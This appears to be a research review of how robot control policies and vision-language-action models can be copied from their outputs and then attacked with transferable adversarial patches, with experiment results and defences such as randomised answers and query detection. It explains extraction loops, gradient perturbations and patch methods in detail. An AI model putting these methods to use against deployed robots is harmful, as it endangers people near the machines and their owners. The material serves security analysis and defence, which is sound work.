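A walking policy outputs twelve continuous numbers. If the original outputs 0.500 for a knee and the copy outputs 0.501, the copy has made an error by the strict definition above. This will happen at practically every step, which makes ε equal to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this is a general problem, because the average size of a copy's errors can shrink towards zero while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend on something close to exact matching, so they do not apply directly to continuous actions.

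Measuring the size of the errors instead leads to a worse result, because a small error can grow exponentially. A simplified example shows how. Let x be a machine's deviation from its intended path, and suppose that

x_{t+1} = ±1.1x_t + u_t

where u_t is the control action (not the u of the DAgger bound). The thief does not know whether the sign is plus or minus, and the recordings do not reveal it, because the victim policy keeps the machine on its path. Near the path, any smooth copy acts roughly like u_t = kx_t for some number k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 on one machine and by k − 1.1 on the other, and no value of k keeps both factors between −1 and 1. With k = −1.1 the copy corrects the deviation at once on one machine and more than doubles it at every step on the other.

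This machine is unstable without control, but Simchowitz and colleagues construct a two-dimensional case in which both candidate machines return to their paths without steering. Each is also stable under its own victim policy, yet a smooth copy without randomness can be unstable on one of them. Over T steps, the copy's error in operation is at least on the order of 1.05^T times its error on the original's states, up to a ceiling. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 in 142 steps, which is less than three seconds of walking. For some machines that are unstable without control, the growth factor is 2, so the same growth takes ten steps. No method that learns only from recordings can prevent it.

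These theorems show that such machines exist, but they don't establish that Spot is one of them. Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and found that the copy's relative shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. The exponential case therefore doesn't always occur, even for a machine that has to keep its balance.

In simulations of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues also found that the copy's error on held-out recordings fell during training while its deviation in operation rose. A thief who tested a copy only against recordings could therefore mistake a bad version for the best one. Copies that committed to chunks of four or eight actions at a time did better, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Since many VLAs output chunks of actions,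 a thief who copies one may avoid some of this deviation.

Other ways to avoid exponential growth favour some attackers over others. Somebody who knows the robot's physics can, in principle, discard every copy that would make it unstable, which helps a rival maker with a good simulator. Alternatively, if the recorded states are spread densely enough around the normal path and the victim policy reliably corrects disturbances, the bound for plain cloning grows only in proportion to T. A thief who owns the robot can obtain such recordings by pushing it, loading it unevenly or walking it over rough ground. An hour of these recordings may teach the thief more than many hours of logs from a robot that patrols a flat factory floor without stumbling, because those logs contain much less information about how the robot recovers.

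### What knowledge of the controller gives an attacker

A saboteur who has a copy of the policy must still use it to mount an attack. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes attacks on control systems by three resources: knowledge of the system, the ability to listen to its sensor readings and commands (disclosure), and the ability to interfere with them (disruption). Knowledge covers the physics of the machine, the controller, and the anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when the readings differ too much from its predictions.

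A stolen policy gives an attacker knowledge of the controller, and often of only part of it. Spot's controller, for example, also includes the torque formula and its settings. The table lists what each class of attack requires, according to Teixeira and colleagues, and its last column adds what a stolen policy would contribute.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Listening | Interference | Contribution of a stolen policy |
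|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: block data | None | None | Blocks readings or commands | None |
| Replay: hide a physical attack behind old readings | None for the replay itself | Records readings | Replaces readings with the recording | None |
| Zero-dynamics: commands whose effects cancel out in the readings | Exact physics | None | Changes commands | None |
| Bias injection: a slow, constant falsification | Long-run response of the controlled machine and the detector | None | Changes readings or commands | Part of the response |
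| Covert: change the machine's behaviour and hide every trace | Physics, controller and detector | All channels | All channels | One of the three parts |

Teixeira and colleagues tested the first four attacks on a laboratory system of four connected water tanks. Blocking 90% of the sensor data had no significant effect on the water levels. In the replay attack, the attacker drained a tank without raising the alarm. The zero-dynamics attack emptied a tank in about 25 seconds, before the detector reacted. The bias attack made a tank overflow after about two and a half minutes, also without raising the alarm. None of these attacks required a copy of the controller itself, and the one that relied most on exact knowledge required knowledge of the tank system's physics.

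An attacker can't infer a machine's physics from its controller alone. Suppose a stolen controller applies the correction u_t = −0.5x_t to a machine that follows x_{t+1} = bx_t + u_t. The controlled machine is stable for any b between −0.5 and 1.5, so an attacker who knows only the controller can't tell whether, without control, the machine would return to its path (b = 0.5) or drift further away at every step (b = 1.2).

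What a thief can learn about the robot's physics therefore depends partly on how they made the copy. Recordings of a running robot show which state followed each action, so a thief who used them to copy the policy can also use them to estimate the physics. The attacker in Zhuang and colleagues' threat model sends made-up states to the policy and receives only actions, which reveal nothing directly about how the robot would move. Someone who owns or has captured the robot can measure its physics whether or not they have copied the policy.

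The framework understates the value of a stolen policy in one respect because it assumes a linear controller. A linear controller's output changes in proportion to its input, so a small error in a sensor reading causes a correspondingly small change in the command. A neural network lacks this proportionality, which makes adversarial examples possible. An attack that uses them requires knowledge of the controller and a way to alter the sensor readings. Knowing the robot's physics is still useful, because the policy alone does not show whether a wrong command will topple the robot or only make it stumble.

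### What has to be measured

None of the error bounds covers a thief who has to guess the inputs. Zhuang and colleagues want the copy to match the original's return, but their attacker has neither the robot nor its reward function and so cannot measure return. The attack instead minimises the difference in actions on a guessed distribution of states, which may resemble neither the states the original visits nor those the copy would visit. Suppose an attacker guesses a range twice as wide as the true one for each of the walking policy's 48 inputs. The true ranges then fill one part in 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, of the guessed space, and a copy could be accurate almost everywhere in that space but useless on the robot. To narrow the guess, Zhuang and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that a policy behaves in a more complex way, and is therefore harder to imitate, on the states it was trained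 for. They support this hypothesis with experiments rather than a proof.

To use these bounds, a thief who does have a robot still needs to know the copy's error on the states the copy itself reaches and how much return its worst mistakes lose. The thief can estimate the error by running the copy and querying the original on those states. By running many episodes, the thief can also measure the loss of return directly, so measured return ratios are better evidence that a copy works than any of these bounds.

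The bounds are even less useful to a saboteur, who needs the copy to match the original on altered inputs, because they all describe average behaviour on states that occur when one of the policies controls the robot. Chen and colleagues' definition covers altered inputs because it requires the copy and the original to agree on every sequence of states, but no finite number of queries can confirm this without further assumptions about the policy. A saboteur can find out whether an attack built on a copy transfers to the original only by trying it on the original.

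## Experiments that copy policies from their behaviour

Between 2019 and 2024, three groups of researchers tested whether an attacker can copy a control policy by recording its inputs and outputs. Each group gave the attacker less knowledge than the one before, from a full view of the simulator and the rewards to no information about the robot. All the target policies controlled simulated machines, and the two earlier groups tested their copies on a task far simpler than walking.

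### With the simulator and the rewards in view

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) took CartPole policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) and recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each. CartPole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The policy receives four numbers, picks one of two actions and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, so the shortest recording covers about two episodes. At the patrol robot's 50 actions a second, the recordings would take 20 to 100 seconds.

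The attacker in this experiment cannot interfere while recording, but sees every state, action and reward and owns a copy of the simulator. The copying method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The copy then takes whichever action has the highest Q. Training starts on the recording alone, and one term of the training error is

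maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where a* is the victim's action and m(a) is 0.8 for every other action and 0 for a*. The term reaches zero only when the victim's action beats each alternative by at least 0.8, which pushes the copy to choose as the victim did. Other terms fit Q to the rewards in the recording. In a later phase the copy practises in the simulator and learns from its own rewards.

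Behzadan and Hsu stopped after 100,000 training steps, which they acknowledge is too few for the copies to reach their best performance, and they report no return ratio. They made the copies to attack the originals, and partly trained copies were good enough for that. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well a copy made from 100 seconds of behaviour would perform the original's task. A high score would also have been hard to interpret, because an attacker with the simulator and the rewards can train a CartPole policy without recording another policy's behaviour.

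### When the attacker doesn't know the training method

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about how the victim policy was trained, so the attack first works out which algorithm trained it, as their theorem requires.

The attacker trains many "shadow" policies in the same environment to learn how each algorithm's policies behave. Chen and colleagues selected 50 policies above a minimum score from each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, 12,500 in total. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. On CartPole it was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy was highest for PPO (99%) and lowest for ACER (54%). Accuracy was higher on the video game Pong, probably because Pong has six possible actions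 and CartPole only two, so each choice reveals more.

The researchers split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from a single shadow policy could land in both, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise individual policies. This is less of a concern because average accuracy was still 78% to 80% on new victims trained with different learning rates or for twice as long, though it fell to 72% when the victims' networks had an extra layer. The classifier can only identify algorithms it has seen, so this stage would fail if a maker used an unusual or secret one.

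The attacker then makes the copy by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour from the copy's. The copy acts in the environment and is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the victim's. The copy learns by reinforcement learning, and the attacker uses the classifier's output to choose the algorithm.

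Chen and colleagues repeated the imitation 30 times on CartPole. Copies of PPO and DQN victims had a good chance of matching the victim's reward when the attacker used the right algorithm, and rarely came close with the wrong one. Even the right algorithm could fail on a given attempt, so the attacker retrains until a copy scores well enough. In one run the paper shows in detail, the first attempt fell short and a later one matched the victim completely.

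The copies also behaved like their victims. The researchers fed the same states to a copy and its victim, sampled 100 actions from each and compared the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For a PPO victim, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states. A shadow policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm differed much more from the victim.

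The attacker's shadow policies could already balance a pole, and training them requires the task's reward, so anyone able to carry out this attack could train a working policy without the victim's. Chen and colleagues also estimate that the imitation stage takes about as much effort as training a new policy. The copy's advantage is that it closely matches the victim's behaviour, which is useful for planning an attack on the victim but not for someone who only wants a policy that does the task. The paper expects the method to work for robot navigation and motion control but does not test it there, so it is unknown whether stealing a policy that is hard to train would be more worthwhile.

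The training algorithm may also matter only for this kind of imitation. Zhuang and colleagues ignored the victim's algorithm and trained their copies by behavioural cloning, which involves no reinforcement learning. They copied policies trained with two algorithms outside Chen and colleagues' pool, some of them almost perfectly.

### Copying without the robot or its simulator

Stealthy Imitation, the attack by Zhuang and colleagues, has to discover what normal inputs look like while it copies the policy, because the attacker has no robot or simulator to record them from. It begins with the guess that every input varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and then repeats four steps:

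1. Draw states from the current guess, send them to the victim policy and record its actions. Each round takes at least 100,000 queries, and more if the guess is wide.
2. Train a copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the victim's answers from the copy's.
4. Give each state s a weight w, which is high where the discriminator easily recognises the victim's answer because the copy hasn't learned to reproduce it. Then update the mean and the standard deviation of the guess for each input:

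μ′ = Σws / Σw

σ′² = Σw(s − μ′)² / Σw

Suppose a round tries the values 0, 1 and 2 for one input, with weights of 1, 1 and 4. The mean of the guess moves from 1 to 1.5, towards the value where the copy did worst, and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.82 to 0.76. The next round will sample more states in that region.

Zhuang and colleagues hypothesise that the states where copying fails are the ones the policy was trained for, so the attack looks for those states. Far outside them, the network tends to do something simple and easy to copy, such as pushing a motor command to its limit. A working controller seldom issues such extreme commands, so the attack also discards every answer that contains an action of exactly −1 or 1, the ends of the allowed range, before training the discriminator.

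Zhuang and colleagues tested this hypothesis on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D and HalfCheetah. They created 600 guesses of the true distribution that were wrong by different amounts. For each guess, they trained a copy on 100,000 queries drawn from it and measured the copy's error on held-out queries. The error was larger when the guess was closer to the true distribution, with rank correlations between error and distance of −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for HalfCheetah. These correlations are strong, but the experiment only tested guesses with wrong means and correct standard deviations.

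The attack uses the same relationship to choose its best guess. In every round it trains a new network on a fixed number of queries, so that errors are comparable between rounds, and it keeps the guess that produced the largest error. At the end it uses a reserve of one million queries on that guess to train the final copy from scratch.

### Results and the time they would take

On Hopper, the attack reached a return ratio of 97% with 5 million queries. The best alternative, which sampled inputs from a fixed and wider distribution, reached 70% with the same number of queries and soon fell below 25%. After 50 million queries, the main run of Stealthy Imitation achieved 98% on Hopper, 101% on Walker2D and 47% on HalfCheetah. A ratio slightly above 100% is probably due to chance, since each figure averages only eight episodes. The table gives the averages of five repetitions and the time the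 queries would take at 50 per second.

| Queries | Time at 50 a second | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 11 hours | 55% | 32% | 31% |
| 5 million | 28 hours | 98% | 36% | 40% |
| 10 million | 56 hours | 96% | 97% | 40% |
| 20 million | 4.6 days | 97% | 99% | 50% |
| 50 million | 11.6 days | 97% | 97% | 64% |

Extra queries do little once the guess has stopped improving. Zhuang and colleagues measure the guess's error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 4.5 means that every input's mean is off by three standard deviations. For Hopper, the error fell from 2.7 to 0.5 (about one standard deviation per input). For HalfCheetah, it fell from 19.6 to 4.7, so the final copy learned mostly from states that the victim seldom visits. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how bad the initial guess can be before the attack stops working.

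An initial guess of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 is also better informed than it sounds, because developers often rescale a network's inputs to roughly this range to make training easier. If the attacker can feed inputs to the policy after the rescaling step, the guess may be good from the start. If they have to send raw sensor readings, some in the thousands and others in the thousandths, the guess could be far worse than it was for HalfCheetah.

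Feeding the policy chosen inputs requires much stronger access than watching a robot. The queries are arbitrary combinations of joint angles and speeds, many of which the robot's body could never reach, so the attacker has to replace the state estimator's output with made-up numbers. The rate of 50 queries a second applies only if the policy has to run at the robot's normal pace. In the laboratory, the whole attack took less than two hours on one graphics processor, even with 50 million queries, which is about 7,000 a second. Training the victim policies on the same hardware had taken from 12 hours to two days.

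Stealthy Imitation is therefore a threat mainly where the attacker has access to the policy but not the machine. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a networked policy that the attacker doesn't own. They also mention cases where the attacker could run the machine, but doing so would be too slow, expensive or conspicuous. Someone who has bought the robot can usually record its normal inputs instead of guessing them.

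The researchers also attacked policies that independent contributors had published for a Franka arm. They call this real-world policy stealing, but the arm was simulated. With 10 million queries, the copies reached return ratios of about 100% for moving the gripper to a target and 70% for picking up and placing an object. With 50 million, they reached 21% for sliding an object to a target. The usual initial guess at the input distribution happened to be nearly correct for these policies, so the researchers shifted the true distribution by three standard deviations and used that as the guess instead. The attacker therefore started with the right standard deviation for every input, which a real attacker would not know.

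The arm tests also show that a good guess doesn't guarantee a good copy. The error of the guess for the sliding task fell by 77%, but the copy was still poor. The researchers suggest that the arm does its important work in the first moments and then waits for the object to arrive, so the copy mostly learned how to wait. When the researchers reserved 3 million queries for the final training set instead of 1 million, the ratio for picking and placing after 50 million queries rose from 41% to 80%.

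No victim in these experiments had more than 25 inputs, whereas the Spot policy has 48. In the main tests, the copies had the same network design as their victims. When the researchers gave the copies more layers or fewer units on the three simulated bodies, the attack estimated the inputs about as well, but the return ratios became more erratic, which the researchers attribute to compounding error.

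### Random answers to impossible questions

Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence that uses the owner's knowledge of which inputs are valid. The policy answers normally if every input lies between its lowest and highest values in training, and otherwise returns a random action. The defence reduced the copy's return ratio after 50 million queries from 98% to 0% on Hopper, from 101% to 7% on Walker2D and from 47% to 4% on HalfCheetah.

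Two effects probably explain why such a simple measure works so well. First, a query counts as invalid if even one input is out of range. If each of 17 inputs has a 90% chance of being valid, only about 17% of queries get a genuine answer (0.9¹⁷). Second, random answers are impossible to predict, so the states outside the valid range become the hardest to imitate, which draws the search away from the real inputs. With the defence in place, the guesses ended up 6% to 9% further from the truth than they began.

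The paper argues that the defence has no downside for the owner because valid queries still get correct answers. This is true in a simulator, but a real robot can also leave its training range by accident. If somebody shoves the patrol robot harder than the simulator did, its body may rotate faster than it did in training. The defence would then send random commands to its twelve motors just when the robot needs to recover. The maker could widen the valid range to prevent this, but that would also give an attacker more genuine answers. Alternatively, the maker could apply the defence only to a remote interface, but if the robot is controlled remotely, the server would still need some way to distinguish a stumble from an attack.

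An attacker may also notice the defence. The victims in these experiments always give the same answer to the same valid query, so an attacker who gets two different answers to one query can tell that it was out of range. Zhuang and colleagues suggest mapping each invalid query to a point inside the range and returning the policy's answer for that point. If the mapping is fixed, an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query, and the command returned is at least one that the policy might issue in normal operation.

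The defence would not stop an attacker who knows what realistic inputs look like. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues gave the attacker the true mean and standard deviation of each input, but not how the inputs depend on each other, and ordinary behavioural cloning was enough to steal the policies. The defence therefore protects a policy from a stranger on the network, but hardly from a rival who owns the robot and can log its sensors for an afternoon. An attacker can also get this information from documentation or from an earlier attack on a policy with the same inputs.

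### Randomised behaviour and query detection

Another option is to make the policy itself less predictable. Behzadan and Hsu propose choosing at random among actions that are almost as good as the best one. If a is the best action in state s, the policy may also take any action a′ for which

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≤ Ω

where Ω is the largest loss the owner will accept. (Their printed algorithm has the inequality the other way round, which would select the bad actions, but their description makes the intention clear.) They did not test the idea, so its cost is unmeasured.

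The patrol robot takes 1,000 actions per episode, so if each can lose up to Ω, the episode can lose up to roughly 1,000Ω. An owner who accepts a loss of 50 points out of 1,000 must therefore set Ω to 0.05. The policy then randomises only where the choice barely matters, so a copy that gets those choices wrong loses almost nothing. This randomisation may still hinder a saboteur who needs the copy to predict the original's exact action, but it offers little protection against a cloner.

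A third possibility, which Chen and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to detect the theft. Stealthy Imitation in its basic form should be easy to spot because its queries are independent random draws. A knee might appear to jump from one extreme to the other within 20 milliseconds, which no real leg can do. A server could compare consecutive inputs and flag impossible changes, but its operator would have to keep a history for each customer and investigate false alarms from faulty sensors and dropped messages.

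An attacker who records a robot in normal use leaves no such trace, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the states are ordinary ones. The number of queries wouldn't stand out either. A robot that queries a server for an action 50 times a second makes 1.44 million queries in an eight-hour shift, so 5 million queries is about three and a half days of work. If the policy runs on the robot itself, there may be no connection for reporting suspicious use.

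### Does any of this apply to VLAs?

The published evidence on policy extraction has advanced little since 2024. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes Stealthy Imitation, concludes that reliable imitation still takes many queries. Zhuang recommends research into attacks that choose each query based on the victim's earlier answers, and leaves applications such as autonomous driving to future work.

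A VLA poses a different problem from a walking policy. Zhuang and colleagues excluded policies that take images because their input range is already known, with each colour value normally between 0 and 255. Knowing the range helps very little, however, because even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values, and almost every random combination looks like static. The attacker needs realistic images, and can get them by pointing a camera at a table. Even images of unrelated subjects may help. The dissertation also describes an attack on medical models that write reports from X-rays, in which the attacker had no medical images and used altered everyday photographs instead. This is evidence that someone can copy part of a large image-and-text model by querying it, although such a model outputs a report rather than a sequence of movements that affect what it sees next.

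Researchers already consider the access needed to copy a policy plausible. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies printed patches that mislead VLAs when placed in view of the camera. One of the attackers it considers can submit images and instructions to the victim model and read the predicted actions. This access would also let someone collect training data for a copy, but the study uses it only to design better patches.

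Recent surveys of robot security contain little about extraction. Gong and colleagues do not include policy theft in their table of model-level risks, or discuss it in their main chapters on the robot's other components, its supporting services or governance. The closest topic they cover is membership inference, which uses a model's responses to work out whether a particular recording was in its training data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) review more than 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI*, but their summary of attacks, which ranges from doctored sensor readings to poisoned memory, does not list model extraction.

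Two further surveys do not single out model theft. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 attack records by where the attacker enters the system. None of its twelve entry points is specific to model theft, although one covers models, data and the supply chain and could include it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers robots that predict the results of their actions, and the seven families of attack it highlights do not include extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, which covers AI models in general, does have a section on extraction.

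These surveys do not commonly cite any experiment that extracts a VLA or a physical robot's policy, though one may have been published. A gap in these surveys is weaker evidence of a lack of research on small policies, because most of them focus on robots with large general-purpose models and have little reason to include Hopper or CartPole. A lack of research also does not mean that the risk is low. The survey of 58 attack records warns that the number of papers on an attack measures researchers' attention, not how often the attack happens.

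### Indirect evidence from distillation and tuning

Developers use a similar method, called knowledge distillation, to copy their own models. They train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", usually so that it can run on cheaper hardware. If a student can learn a large robot policy's behaviour this way, that behaviour can be copied from outputs, at least in principle. But the owner has advantages that a thief lacks. Zhuang and colleagues note that distillation normally uses the teacher's original training data, and that many methods designed to work without it need the teacher's weights instead. A successful distillation therefore sets an optimistic limit on what a thief could achieve with the same number of queries.

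The way developers tune VLAs is probably better evidence. Tuning is ordinary imitation learning, and 100 demonstrations per task were enough for the best scores in the trials by Nguyen and colleagues. A thief could let the victim's robot perform a task 100 times, record the camera images, joint positions and actions, and tune a free VLA on the recordings. A policy may even be easier to copy than a group of human operators, who each do the task slightly differently. If the robot lets its owner record the actions, the thief would need no more access to the server than a paying customer has.

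A copy made this way would cover only the recorded tasks, and it might save very little money. Collecting 100 one-minute demonstrations by teleoperation, at $118 an hour, would cost about $200. The theft becomes worthwhile if the victim's robot is faster or more reliable than a human operator, or if a finished skill needs far more data. Copying 2,000 hours of demonstrations would save $236,000, but the victim's robot would have to work for 83 days without a break, or several robots would have to share the job.

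Copying a VLA's general abilities would be much harder, since the thief would have to record a wide range of objects, rooms and instructions without knowing which ones the model handles well. The experiments above don't show how many recordings that would take, because each victim policy performs a single task and all but the Pong policies take at most a few dozen numbers as input. Chen and colleagues report no return ratios for the Pong policies.

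## Experiments that use a copy to attack the original or expose its training

A copy that would be worthless as a product can still be useful to a saboteur, who can search it offline, where the owner can't see, for inputs that cause wrong actions. The search helps only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input designed to cause a wrong action in the copy also causes one in the original.

### How a small change flips an action

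The simplest method takes one step along the gradient:

s′ = s + ε·sign(∇L)

Here s is the normal input and L is a loss that grows as the network's usual action becomes less likely. The gradient ∇L measures how L changes with each input number, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change. Every number moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the usual action less likely.

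Suppose a copy of a CartPole policy pushes the cart right whenever this score is positive:

0.2x + 0.5v + 3θ + ω

The inputs are the cart's position x and speed v, and the pole's angle θ and rotation speed ω. At x = 0.1, v = −0.2, θ = 0.02 and ω = 0.05, the score is 0.03, so the copy pushes right. The attacker lowers all four inputs by ε = 0.01. The score falls by 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 3 + 1) = 0.047 to −0.017, so the copy pushes left.

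Now suppose the original's four coefficients are 0.2, 0.4, 3.2 and 0.9. In the unaltered state its score is 0.049, so it pushes right, as the copy does. The attack lowers that score only to 0.002, so the original still pushes right. The attack doesn't transfer, even though the two policies agree on the unaltered state. Doubling ε would change both policies' actions.

Small changes to each input add up, so changes too faint to notice can have a large combined effect on a small camera image, which has about 150,000 inputs compared with CartPole's four. Cameras are also easier to reach, since anyone can put an object in front of one. To alter the 48 numbers a walking policy takes as input, an attacker has to tamper with the sensors or the software behind them. Most recent attacks on VLAs use a patch, a picture that covers a small part of the camera's view and that the attacker can alter as much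 as they like.

### Early tests on CartPole and Pong

Behzadan and Hsu applied the one-step method to their nine CartPole copies, with ε = 0.01. At each step they looked for a change to the input that altered the copy's action and, if they found one, tested it on the original. The table gives the average number of steps per 500-step episode on which the original's action also changed.

| Victim's training algorithm | Copy made from 5,000 observations | 2,500 | 1,000 |
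|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO | 174 | 113 | 75 |

For all three algorithms, perturbations calculated on a copy transferred to the original more often when the copy was made from more observations, but even those from the best copy changed the original's action on only 35% of steps. The experiment doesn't show how much these changes hurt the original's performance, because a wrong push at a harmless moment counts as much as one that drops the pole. It also lacks a control, such as random perturbations of the same size or perturbations calculated on an independently trained policy, which would presumably have changed some actions too.

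In a second experiment, the attacker used the copy's estimates of future reward to identify the worst action in each state, and trained a separate network to decide when to force it. The victims lost between 478 and 491 of a possible 500 points, after an average of six to eleven interventions. The interventions were few partly because the episodes were short. A loss of 491 points means that the pole fell after about nine steps, and the attacker interfered in seven or eight of them. Behzadan and Hsu also assumed that every attempt to force an action succeeded, although some attempts failed in their own transfer tests.

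Chen and colleagues ran a transfer test on Atari Pong, in which the policy sees the game's screen. They generated 1,000 adversarial examples on each attacking model with ε = 0.15. These examples fooled the victim more often when the attacking model was a copy trained with the victim's algorithm. Victims trained with PPO were generally harder to fool. The researchers conclude that extraction significantly improves attacks.

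The Pong test doesn't establish that copying helps an attacker, because Chen and colleagues compared the copy only with policies trained with other algorithms. They did not include an independently trained policy that used the victim's algorithm, so the gain may come from knowing the algorithm and not from copying. Their explanation, that models trained with the same algorithm have similar gradients, would apply equally to such a policy. On CartPole, their copy behaved much more like its victim than an independently trained policy with the same algorithm did, so it is plausible that copying also helps an attacker.

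### Patches built on public models

A saboteur does not need to steal a copy of a VLA if attacks computed on a free model such as OpenVLA or π0 also work on commercial robots.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, built patches on OpenVLA that cover 5% of the image. Earlier patches tried to distort the robot's actions directly and tended to work only on the model they were made for. Theirs instead disturbs the network's internal description of the scene, which different VLAs appear to build in similar ways. In their measurements, a linear formula predicted about 65% of the variation in one model's internal features from those of another. If such a formula holds, they prove that

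‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − e

where Δz is the change that the patch causes in the features of the attacker's model and Δg is the change in the victim's. The number σ is the least by which the formula can scale a change, and e limits the part that the formula doesn't explain. With σ = 0.5 and e = 2, a change of size 10 in the attacker's model guarantees a change of at least 3 in the victim's. For less similar models, σ shrinks or e grows until the guarantee is worthless.

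The patches worked much better on OpenVLA-OFT, an improved model tuned from OpenVLA, than on π0, which has a different design and different training data. Lu and colleagues tested them in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of household tasks. On OpenVLA itself, the patch raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 99.5%. On OpenVLA-OFT, it raised failures from 1.8% to 94.3% for a version trained on all four groups, and from 3% to 56.5% for versions trained on one group each. On π0, failures rose only from 8% to 14%. A patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate by almost five percentage points, so much of the small effect on π0 could come from having any patch in view.

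Lu and colleagues also built patches from recordings of real robots. These patches made the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all four groups fail 60% of the time. They label these results "physical", but the victim models were still running in the simulator. In the only test on a real robot, the robot attempted three tasks three times each with a patch in view and failed all nine attempts.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, obtained broader transfer by exploiting the fact that every VLA for a robot arm has to find its own arm in the picture. Their patch suppresses the real arm's features and imitates an arm somewhere else, so the model plans its movement from the wrong starting point. They built the patch on an OpenVLA model tuned for one group of LIBERO tasks and tested it on that model and eleven others, with 500 simulated attempts each. It caused failure in 100% of attempts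 on the model it was built on and 61.6% on average across the others.

The results behind that average varied widely. The patch made the three other OpenVLA models fail almost every time. Failure rates ranged from 25% to 100% on four models of a second design, UniVLA, and from 12% to 28% on four models of a third, CronusVLA. The CronusVLA models failed 4% to 14% of the time without any patch, so the attack made them noticeably worse, but they still worked most of the time.

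Access to the victim's weights did not always produce the most harmful patch. Fu and colleagues built patches on UniVLA models that had been tuned on different tasks. The patch made for the version tuned on the Goal tasks caused that version to fail 64% of the time, but a patch made for a sibling tuned on the Object tasks caused the Goal version to fail 78% of the time. At least for this method, the victim's fragility can therefore matter more than whether the attacker has its exact weights. An ordinary picture of a robot arm, made without any calculation on a model, raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA model from 16% to 66%.

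### Attacks that use only the victim's outputs

An attacker who can send images to the victim and read the resulting actions can also optimise the patch against the victim itself. DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tries many variations of a natural-looking picture, measures how far each moves the robot's output towards an action the attacker has chosen, and keeps adjusting the picture accordingly. The researchers ran the attack both with and without the victim's weights, which gives the most direct comparison available.

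On OpenVLA, patches calculated with the weights caused failure in 100% of simulated attempts. With patches found from outputs alone, the failure rate was 86.0%, or 79.3% when the researchers developed the patches on a model trained on real-world recordings. An unoptimised patch caused failure in 39.5% of attempts, so the outputs gave the attacker most of the benefit of having the weights. On π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the failure rate was 100% with or without the weights. The transferred patch of Lu and colleagues caused a failure rate of only 26.0% on that model, slightly more than the 20.8% for an unoptimised patch.

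The table brings together the simulated results. Where a row covers several models, the figures are averages.

| Study | Victim | What the attacker used | Failures without a patch | Failures with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | Victim's weights | 23.5% | 99.5% |
| | OpenVLA-OFT, all four task groups | Weights of a public relative | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| | π0 | Weights of an unrelated model | 8.0% | 14.0% |
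| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA, one version | Victim's weights | 16.0% | 100% |
| | OpenVLA, three other versions | Weights of a close relative | 28.7% | 99.9% |
| | UniVLA, four versions | Weights of a different design | 5.1% | 73.6% |
| | CronusVLA, four versions | Weights of a different design | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA | Victim's weights | 23.5% | 100% |
| | OpenVLA | Victim's outputs | 23.5% | 86.0% |
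| | π0-FAST | Victim's weights | 14.5% | 100% |
| | π0-FAST | Victim's outputs | 14.5% | 100% |

Attacking without the weights takes longer and risks detection. With the weights, DURA reached a high success rate within minutes on one graphics processor. Without them, it used 204,800 queries per patch by default. A server that answers five requests a second would need over 11 hours to process that many, and longer if testing one patch on several scenes takes several requests. The owner could also notice a customer who submits the same scenes thousands of times with a slightly different picture in each. With a sixteenth of the queries, the attack still produced a 49% failure rate.

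Attacking the victim directly seems to take fewer queries than copying it first. Stealthy Imitation needed 5 million queries to copy a policy for the simulated Hopper, and that policy is far simpler than a VLA. With that many queries, an attacker could make about 24 DURA patches. Copying would make more sense only for an attacker who wanted many different attacks, or who had brief access and planned to do the rest of the work unobserved.

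The researchers also printed a patch and placed it in the workspace of a real Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch was in view, resumed when somebody removed it and stopped again when it returned. They demonstrated this on only one task and reported no success rate, but the result shows that the patch can still work when printed and viewed under real lighting.
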